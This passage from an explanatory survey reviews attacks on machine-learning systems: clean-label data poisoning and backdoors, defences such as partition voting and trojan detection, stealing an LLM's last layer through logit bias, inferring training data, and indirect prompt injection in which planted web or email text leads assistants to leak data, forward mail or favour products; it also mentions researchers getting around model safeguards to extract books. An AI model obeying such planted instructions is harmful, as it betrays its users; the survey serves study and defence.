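Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed an attack that works even when the developer trains the whole network from scratch. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on the training examples. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, these steps would teach the model the wrong answer. A labeller would probably catch that. The attacker instead alters other images, which keep their correct labels, until they push the parameters in the same direction. To do this, the attacker minimises

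$$B=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's error on the wrongly labelled target and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. (Demontis and colleagues used a similar cosine to explain why attacks transfer, but their gradients describe changes to the input, while these describe changes to the parameters.)

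For example, a model with two parameters might have a $g_t$ of (3, 4). If the unaltered images have a gradient of (4, −3), the two are at right angles, the cosine is 0, and a small training step on those images has almost no effect on the target. If the attacker alters the images until their gradient is (4, 3), the cosine rises to 24/25, or 0.96. A small step that reduces the error on these images then also moves the model towards the wrong answer for the target, almost as fast as training on the mislabelled target would.

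The attacker can match the gradients only on a network they have, whereas the victim's network starts with different random parameters that change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attack makes progress at every step as long as the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The proof can't guarantee that the gradients will stay aligned, but they did in a training run that the researchers measured.

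Developers also tend to crop and flip images at random during training, which can disrupt the poison. In one test on small images, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker simulated the same crops and flips while designing the poison, much as Athalye and colleagues had simulated camera views.

Geiping and colleagues then attacked models trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack worked 80% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard network design that the attacker knew the victim was using. They used a public network as the substitute and designed the poison in less than four hours on a graphics processor.

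### Tests on Google's AutoML

Two groups tested their poison on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers on datasets customers uploaded, without revealing the network's design or the training method.

The first was *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), which simulates two steps of the victim's training, measures how they affect the target, and uses the result to adjust the poisoned images. It does this on 24 substitute networks at different stages of training, so that the poison doesn't depend on any one network. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching for their test.

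| | Huang and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images) | ImageNet (just under 950,000 images uploaded) |
| Substitute's design | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Share of data poisoned | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Targets | 10 birds | 1 otter |
| Models trained by AutoML | 20 | 5 |
| Result | Over 15% classified the target as a dog | 1 of 5 ranked "Labrador retriever" first for the otter, and all 5 ranked it in the top five |

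Both attacks affected a system whose design was unknown, but neither worked reliably. Geiping and colleagues also had to allow each pixel value to change by up to 32, four times the limit in the 80% result.

Both groups designed their poison without querying AutoML and queried the finished models only to see whether the attack had worked, so these results are about $p_0$, the chance of success without mapping. An attacker could have queried the training process itself by training trial models in their own AutoML account and keeping whichever poison worked best. This might have raised the success rate considerably, but neither group reported trying it.

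The percentages of poisoned data also make the second attack sound easier than it would be. Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are roughly equal in size, 0.1% of the dataset is about one whole class. The poisoned images were all Labradors, so the attacker had to alter nearly every Labrador in the training set. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% of the data is 250 images, or one in 20 of the dog images. Huang and colleagues recommend that developers not let any one source supply much of a dataset, or even of a single class.

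### Attackers who know only part of the system

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) studied how well poisoning works when the attacker lacks some of the knowledge that other papers assume. They varied what the attacker knew about the model's features, learning algorithm and training data, and which features the attacker could change.

Among other systems, Suciu and colleagues targeted a detector of malicious Android apps that used 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. To get one particular malicious app past the detector, the attacker adds some of that app's features to harmless apps and gets these modified apps into the training data, so that the detector learns to associate those features with harmless software. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal for labelling. Where VirusTotal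 still labelled the original app harmless, it also labelled 89% of the modified versions harmless.

Before releasing the poison, the attacker tests it on a substitute. This table compares the success rate the attacker saw there with the actual rate on the victim's detector:

| What the attacker knew | Success seen on the substitute | Actual success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 50% | 50% |
| Everything except the learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
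| A tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |

The attackers who knew the least about the features were the most overconfident. They wouldn't discover their mistake until the developer had retrained the detector on the poisoned data.

These results are also the strongest support in this research for mapping a model before poisoning it. An attacker who knew 20% of the features could in principle discover some of the others by altering apps and seeing how the detector classified them. This could add at most 47 percentage points, the difference between 3% and 50%. The real gain would probably be much smaller, since queries wouldn't reveal all the features. Suciu and colleagues didn't test this approach.

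Hiding the model's design protected an image classifier much less. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and 65% to 67% of the time when the attacker's substitute model had a different number of layers or neurons.

An attacker's control over the data could matter more than their knowledge of the model. One system predicted which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. Even an attacker who knew everything about the system succeeded only 6% of the time, because posting on Twitter couldn't change the features that came from vulnerability databases.

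### How the setup changes the results

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated four published attacks and then changed one part of each experiment at a time. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in roughly its original setup, but only 51% under more standard training that included random crops and flips. The success rate of an attack that surrounds the target with several poisoned images fell from 88% to 19%. A backdoor attack's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the researchers replaced an outdated network with ResNet-18. Some images meant to be inconspicuous were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat.

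Schwarzschild and colleagues object to percentages as a measure of how much data the attacker controls, because poisoning the same percentage of a larger or smaller dataset can give very different results. (The distinction between the share and the number of poisoned examples matters again with language models, which a small number of documents can poison.)

They also created a standard test in which the victim trains a network from scratch and the attacker can alter 1% of the images. The four earlier attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. Gradient matching did much better, as Geiping and colleagues reported, but its success depended on the substitutes:

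| Substitutes | Victim uses ResNet-18 | Victim uses MobileNet-V2 | Victim uses VGG11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

An attacker who used only ResNet-18 substitutes did badly if the victim used VGG11, but an attacker who didn't know the victim's design could use all three designs as substitutes. If the attacker had learned from queries that the victim used ResNet-18, they could have switched to four ResNet-18s and gained six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a test with 100 trials. Queries would be more useful if the victim's design were unlike any of the attacker's substitutes.

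These findings make the threat seem smaller, but they do not remove it. In response to the benchmark, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) points out that the attacks still succeed in many settings and that stronger ones may follow. Gradient matching, which appeared within months of the benchmark, supports that view.

### Filtering out unusual examples

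The simplest defence is to try to find and delete suspicious training examples. If a frog image has been poisoned so that its internal features resemble an aeroplane's, its nearest neighbours in feature space are mostly aeroplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes removing images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours.

This works less well against poison that doesn't rely on collisions. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 images in CIFAR-10 by gradient matching, then applied an outlier filter. The filter removed 500 images, 248 of them poisoned. The poisoned images made up 40% of their class, so deleting 500 images from that class at random would have caught about 200.

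Nelson and colleagues had protected a spam filter by rejecting messages that made it less accurate. When Suciu and colleagues used the same approach against 97 successful attacks on the Android detector, it found none of the poisoned apps, because each one did little damage by itself. Even when the defense was told which app the detector had misclassified, it corrected only 15% of the attacks.

Developers can instead limit how much any one example influences the model. Differentially private training does this by adding noise to the gradients. But Geiping and colleagues found that keeping their attack's success rate below 15% took enough noise to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20%.

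### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

An organisation that gets a model from someone else may never see the training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore funded TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 and looked for backdoors, or "trojans", in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

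Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has others to compare them with, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion starts from the model's behaviour and searches for a trigger that would cause it. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger, but it requires a lot of computation.

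Trigger inversion is unlikely to detect poison made by feature collision or gradient matching. Those attacks make the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered image, so there is no trigger to find.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which nobody planted. A model trained on photos of cows in fields may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass, and someone could exploit this in the same way as a backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. An attacker also has reason to query a model before poisoning it, because it may already have a usable weakness.

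A defender who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The methods TrojAI tested could weaken backdoors, but Reese and colleagues say that removing them completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Techniques developed for images needed a lot of work before they could be used on text. Large language models were the hardest case, because they have too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models, and recommend combining several safeguards, including sourcing data carefully and monitoring models after release.

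### Guarantees from separate training sets

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense that doesn't require finding the poison. The developer divides the training data into $k$ partitions, trains a separate model on each and classifies each input by a vote among the models.

A hash function assigns each example to a partition numbered from 0 to $k-1$. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move the others. Training must also be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model. One added example can then affect only one model and change only one vote.

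Suppose there are 100 partitions. For a particular image, 70 models vote "stop sign", 20 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote for other classes. The best the attacker can hope for is that each poisoned example lands in a different partition and switches a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two:

| Poisoned examples added | Votes for "stop sign" | Votes for "speed limit" |
|---:|---:|---:|
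| 0 | 70 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 24 | 46 | 44 |
| 25 | 45 | 45 |

After 24 poisoned examples, "stop sign" still wins by two votes. Switching any of the 10 votes for other classes would narrow the gap by only one each, so the attacker can't do better that way. A 25th example could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the class that comes first in a fixed list. In general, the answer can't change if the number of added examples is at most

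$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here that gives $\lfloor 49/2\rfloor=24$ or $\lfloor 50/2\rfloor=25$.

The guarantee is weaker if the attacker alters existing examples, as both Huang and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues did. Altering an example may change its hash, which moves it from one partition to another. That can change two votes, so as few as 12 altered examples can change 24 votes.

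As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, including every parameter and the hash function. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. For CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine added examples. The AutoML attack on the same dataset used 250 poisoned images, so the defence might still stop it in practice but can't guarantee that it will.

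Finite Aggregation improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. There may not be room for much more improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is correct, voting across partitions already comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the individual models need as few training examples as possible.

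## From 2023: what language-model APIs reveal about weights, data and sources

Tramèr and colleagues could copy small models exactly because each answer from an API gave them an equation in the model's parameters. Nobody knows how to do this for a whole large language model, which has billions of parameters in many layers. Researchers have instead tried to learn specific facts about these models, such as the size of one layer, the mix of languages in the training data, or whether that data included a particular document. An attacker might use such facts to decide what to write and where to publish it.

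### Finding the size of a hidden layer

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, $g$. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of parameters, $W$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$z=Wg$$

The model then converts the scores $z$, called logits, into probabilities. There are far more scores than hidden numbers. In LLaMA 7B, an openly available model, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 scores.

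Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this imbalance gives away the length of the hidden vector. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and a hidden vector of two numbers. An outsider sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

| Prompt | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" | "bird" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
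| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row is twice the first minus the second. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two, because every score is computed from the same two hidden numbers. The number of independent rows, known as the rank, is two, which is the length of the hidden vector. With a real model, the attacker collects outputs for random prompts until new ones no longer increase the rank.

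Rounding errors complicate this by making every row look slightly independent of the others. The attacker therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the drop came at 2,047, one short of the true length.

The same calculation also recovers the last layer itself, up to an unknown square matrix $G$. Replacing $W$ with $WG$ and $g$ with $G^{-1}g$ would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version the provider uses. Even without this ambiguity, the attacker would have only a small part of the model. The last layer of LLaMA 7B has about 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers.

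### Recovering scores that the API doesn't show

No commercial API they knew of returned every score. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. Together, these features were enough to recover every score.

Suppose "the" is the most likely next token and the attacker wants the score of "zebra", a much lower-ranked token. Adding 20 to the score of "zebra" brings it into the top five. If its log-probability is now 8 higher than that of "the", its original score must have been 12 lower. Each query can reveal four such differences, and repeating this across the vocabulary gives a full row of scores.

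With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

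OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. They recovered the whole layer only for ada, with fewer than 20 million queries, and babbage, with fewer than 40 million. The queries were cheap because each used only a few tokens.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true embedding size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have raised the estimate. Models with that embedding size usually have about 7 billion parameters, but the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its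 parameters for each token. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either guess.

Finlayson and colleagues focused more on using the outputs to identify a model. A model's possible outputs form a small subspace of all conceivable outputs, and two models are very unlikely to share the same one. In their tests on Pythia, an output fitted the subspace of the training checkpoint that produced it but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. An auditor could use this to tell whether a provider has changed its model. If the outputs change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have edited its hidden instructions or retrained only the earlier layers.

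This could be more useful to an attacker than the size of a layer, because if a company's private API turned out to be serving an openly available model, the attacker could download that model instead of training a substitute. The attacker could also take a change in the subspace as a sign that earlier measurements might be out of date. But a provider can avoid a match by fine-tuning an open model slightly, so the test can't rule out that a service started from one.

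### What providers stopped returning

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that a provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, add noise to the scores, or refuse queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The last option makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees only which token the model picks can still raise the bias on another token until the model picks that one instead, then use binary search to find the bias at which the choice switches, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters.

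Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this extra cost. They also pointed out that the cost falls once someone has mapped the subspace, because a few thousand scores then determine all the others. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 dimensions, a full output would take about 800 queries instead of 20,000. One attacker could pay for the mapping and publish it for others to use.

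The restrictions have continued to change. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that offered logit bias and the log-probability of only the most likely token, which was still enough for the binary search. The goal was to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the recovered scores. Knowing that prompt would help with an attack like the misleading signs of Burbano and colleagues, who assumed that the attacker already knew a robot's standing instructions. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI doesn't give access to probabilities for GPT-5 and Anthropic's APIs don't return log-probabilities, although OpenAI's documentation for its chat API still lists log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens.

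Hiding the probabilities may not be enough if customers can still bias tokens. In October 2026, Chen and Gong reported in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that they had recovered the complete last layer of a small model, again up to an unknown matrix, from the chosen tokens alone. They also found that rounding errors from adding the bias reveal the absolute size of the scores, which earlier methods couldn't determine. A provider can prevent that second leak by subtracting the highest score before adding the bias. Removing logit bias would have stopped every method Finlayson and colleagues knew of, but customers with legitimate uses for it would have lost it too.

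For now, knowing the last layer seems to be of little use to an attacker. Using gradients to design an adversarial input requires all the layers, and Carlini and colleagues left attacks that build on the stolen layer to future work. A competitor who wants the model's abilities would do better to train on its answers (distillation).

### Estimating the data mixture from a tokenizer

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it, is a better source of information about the training data than the last layer, which shows nothing about it directly. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated the mix of languages and types of text in the data used to train a tokenizer by reading the published file, without querying any model.

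Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text. For instance, it might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order, so the list shows which pair was most common at each step.

If category $i$ makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the text and contains pair $p$ with frequency $c_{i,p}$, then merging pair $m$ next implies that

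$$\sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,m}\ \ge\ \sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,p}\qquad\text{for every other pair }p$$

The frequencies can come from any similar sample of each category. Suppose the text contains only English and Dutch, and that three pairs occur this often per million characters:

| Pair | English | Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 2 |

Let $a$ be the share of English. If the tokenizer merged A before B, then $30a+5(1-a)\ge a+20(1-a)$, so $44a\ge15$ and English made up at least 34% of the mixture. If it then merged B before C, $a+20(1-a)\ge 8a+2(1-a)$, so English made up at most 72%. Thousands of merges, each compared with many other pairs, can narrow the range until little uncertainty remains. Because the samples never match the real data perfectly, Hayase and colleagues allowed slight violations of the inequalities and looked for the shares that minimized the total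 violation.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five types of English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), the typical error was about 1.3 points, because these share more vocabulary. The method would presumably struggle to tell one news site from another, and a poisoner would want to know which sites the training data included.

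For commercial tokenizers, they estimated that the data was 99% English for GPT-2, 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% non-English for GPT-4o. An early Claude tokenizer had apparently learned from 58% code. These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, and developers may train the model on something else. Meta had published the composition of the data used to train the first LLaMA model, which allows a comparison:

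| Source | Reported share of the model's data | Estimated share of the tokenizer's data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web collections | 82% | 11.3% |
| Books | 4.5% | 23.1% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Academic papers | 2.5% | 8% |

Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mostly on books because books use more standard vocabulary. Anyone who inferred the model's data from the tokenizer would have overestimated the share of books fivefold. Reused tokenizers cause a similar problem. Llama 3, for example, took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer. A company can also keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

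### Getting a model to reproduce its training text

A model sometimes memorises passages of its training data word for word, and an attacker who gets it to repeat one learns something about where the data came from. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. Text is "discoverably" memorised if the model continues it correctly when given the real beginning, and "extractably" memorised if someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces it. An attacker usually has to rely on extractable memorisation.

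Nasr and colleagues first tested open models whose training data was public. They prompted each with short random snippets from Wikipedia and counted an output as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. Between 0.1% and 1.4% of the output qualified, and larger models memorised more.

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 to extract more than 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo. The longest was over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT had seemed much safer at first. Its training data was secret, so they compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text, and only 0.02% matched. It had been trained to converse instead of continuing arbitrary text, but they found an unusual kind of request that eventually made it abandon the conversation and produce text like that on the internet. Of the outputs they checked for personal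 information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The technique didn't work on any other production model they tried. Still, it showed that training a model to behave as a chatbot can hide memorised text without removing it, so a low rate of leakage in ordinary use is weak evidence that little can leak.

The matches were also a clue to the sources of ChatGPT's data. Of the four datasets the researchers used, RefinedWeb, a public collection of a terabyte of web text, produced the fewest matches. The researchers suggested that the model's data more closely resembled two of the others, Dolma and The Pile. This might help an attacker decide which public collections to try to poison. But similar collections contain many of the same pages, so a match doesn't show that the developer used that dataset. A manual web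 search found matches for 150 of 494 outputs, compared with 70 in the four datasets' nine terabytes, so the datasets missed much of what the model had memorised.

Researchers have since extracted text from newer models, mostly text they had chosen in advance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes giving four models a short passage from the beginning of a book and asking for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The extraction didn't always succeed. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public API made it output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Both methods work better for confirming a suspected source than for discovering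 an unknown one.

Output that matches existing text doesn't always prove that the model memorised that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that count passages short enough for a model to predict without memorising them, or that use prompts containing the text they are supposed to extract. A model asked to repeat a paragraph will do so whether or not it was trained on that paragraph. Testing the same procedure on similar text from outside the training data would expose this mistake. Other researchers object that models can reproduce real text that didn't appear word for word in their training data.

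### Can an outsider tell whether a document was in the training data?

Models never reproduce most of their training documents verbatim. Membership inference tries to detect these documents by checking whether the model predicts a given document unusually well. The simplest version uses the model's average error on the document's tokens, and more careful versions adjust for how predictable the text is in general.

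Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher membership score than a random document from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data is public. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best result for the largest model was 0.58.

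They give two main reasons. The first is that developers train large models on so much text that a model typically sees each document only about once, which leaves little trace. The second is that documents outside the training data often share passages with documents inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles held out from training also appeared in the training data.

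Some earlier studies had reported much higher AUCs, of around 0.8. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of test documents. Those studies took training documents from before a model's cut-off date and non-training documents from after it, so a method could score well by detecting how recent a document was.

But the methods they tested were fairly weak. Stronger ones train many "reference models", some with the document and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles. If models trained on a document have an average error of around 2.9 on it and the others average 3.0, a target with an error of 2.91 was probably trained on it too, provided that the errors don't vary much within each group. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference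 models to test whether this would solve the problem.

It helped somewhat. With 128 reference models per attack and typical training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It exceeded 0.7 only under other training conditions. For example, training a small model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters, and the AUC showed no steady trend with size, so the result for a commercial model is hard to predict. An attacker also couldn't realistically train 128 imitations of a commercial model.

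Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easy a document was to extract and how easy it was to identify by membership inference. Failing to extract a document is therefore weak evidence about whether membership inference would detect it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles might suggest. Strong attacks can detect real signs of what a language model was trained on, but these are usually too weak to reliably show whether a single document was included. Fine-tuning data is more exposed, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

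Membership inference may work better when many documents are tested together. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that it still works on large language models, but only this way. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and a method has an AUC of 0.55. Training documents then score about 0.18 standard deviations higher than others on average, which is almost useless for judging one document. But the average score of 400 independent documents has a standard deviation one-twentieth as large, so the same difference is about 3.6 standard deviations of that average.

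This matters for poisoning because it is usually more useful for an attacker to know whether a developer collects a certain website than whether it used one particular page, and the site may have thousands of pages to test. The attacker would still need comparable pages that the developer definitely didn't use, and choosing newer ones would repeat the mistake that misled earlier researchers. Most of these methods also rely on the probabilities of text that the user supplies, which many commercial APIs don't return. OpenAI once offered them but removed the option.

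### Measuring which evidence a model follows

Membership tests concern the training data. For the documents that a chatbot retrieves, an outsider can measure the model's reliance more directly.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes such an experiment. The researchers gave a model a controversial yes-or-no question with two paragraphs, one supporting each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. A paragraph's "win rate" was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

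The order of the paragraphs can affect the answer, so the researchers tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a paragraph won 80% of the time when it came first and 40% when it came second, its win rate would be 60%. Someone who tested only the first order would mistake part of the effect of position for a preference for the text.

They also asked models directly whether a paragraph was convincing, but the replies had little correlation with the win rates. An attacker who wants to know what sways a model therefore has to run comparisons instead of asking it. A model's stated confidence may be unreliable as well. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models used unreliable evidence in their answers, but their confidence did not reflect its unreliability.

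A commercial AI search service is harder to study in this way because it chooses the documents itself. An outsider could ask it many questions and count how often it cites each site. But a site might appear often because the search engine ranks it highly, because the model is more likely to use its text, or because few other sites cover the topic. A citation also doesn't show that the source changed the answer. Testing that would require comparing answers with and without the source, which ordinary users usually can't do unless they control the page.

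### What an attacker would learn

| Method | What an attacker could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the last layer | The model's width, part of its parameters, and signs of an update | Almost all the other parameters, and what the training data contained |
| Reading the tokenizer | Rough shares of languages, code and broad types of text | Whether the model's own data had the same mix, and which sites supplied it |
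| Extracting training text | Particular passages the model memorised, and perhaps where they came from | What else was in the data, and how much each source supplied |
| Membership inference | Possibly whether a large collection was in the data | Whether a single document was, in most cases |
| Comparing conflicting documents | Which of the tested texts the model's answers follow | Whether a search service would retrieve the text in the first place |

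All the evidence about training data also comes from existing models, whereas poisoned data is meant for a later one. A website that supplied text to several past models is probably a reasonable guess for the next one, but an attacker might be able to make the same guess from public descriptions of web datasets, without querying a model.

An attacker can also use document comparisons more immediately. They can write several versions of a web page, test them against competing pages on the current model and, while that model is still in use, publish the version it picked most often.

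## From 2023: text planted where language models will read it

A web page can act as an adversarial input once a language model reads it. The page's author doesn't need to use the model or know its parameters. Someone else asks a question, the system fetches the page to help answer it, and the page's text becomes part of the model's input. An email or a shared document can reach a model in the same way.

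### Instructions inside a document

When a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, the model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every email, including those from strangers. Developers can put markers between these parts, but nothing forces the model to treat an email purely as material to summarise. If one email contains an instruction to forward the others to an outside address, an assistant that can send mail may carry it out.

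Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting instructions in text that a language model will read. (In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules.) They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, and it followed instructions hidden from the user on that page.

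An attacker can publish such text on a website and use ordinary search engine optimisation to raise the site's ranking. The attacker can also put it in a code repository that a programming assistant reads, in an email, or in a passage that a person copies and pastes into a chatbot without noticing what it contains. The instructions might make the model reveal the user's data, recommend a phishing site or leave out certain sources. An email assistant might also send the instructions to other people's assistants. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps.

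They also point out that the attack requires almost no knowledge of the model. Developers train language models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a sentence that works on one has a fair chance of working on another. An attacker who wants to study the target first can easily do so. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants a web page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and exploits what the system then does to gain further access.

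### Text that misinforms or promotes

Planted text can make a false claim or praise a product without containing any instructions. A model that does exactly what the user asked may repeat it, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not detect it.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tried both kinds of text on commercial systems. They set up web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing's chatbot to choose between these and real ones:

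| Camera | How often Bing recommended it |
|---|---:|
| Fictitious, ordinary page | 34.0% |
| Fictitious, page with hidden instructions | 59.4% |
| Real, from an established brand | 57.9% |

In a test with two fictitious cameras, Bing recommended both every time. When one camera's page included hidden instructions, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as its rival, because it often left the rival out of its answer.

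Explicit instructions worked best in search, although greeting the chatbot by name and promoting the product was sometimes enough. Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside services that a model can choose to call. Mild praise in a plugin's description didn't influence the models' choices, but wildly exaggerated claims did, even without an instruction to select the plugin. The most successful attack made a plugin 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable competitor.

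If sellers all use these methods, they can all end up worse off. When four pages competed, each seller could gain by adding hidden instructions, whatever the others did. But as more sellers added them, the chatbots recommended all the products less often, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

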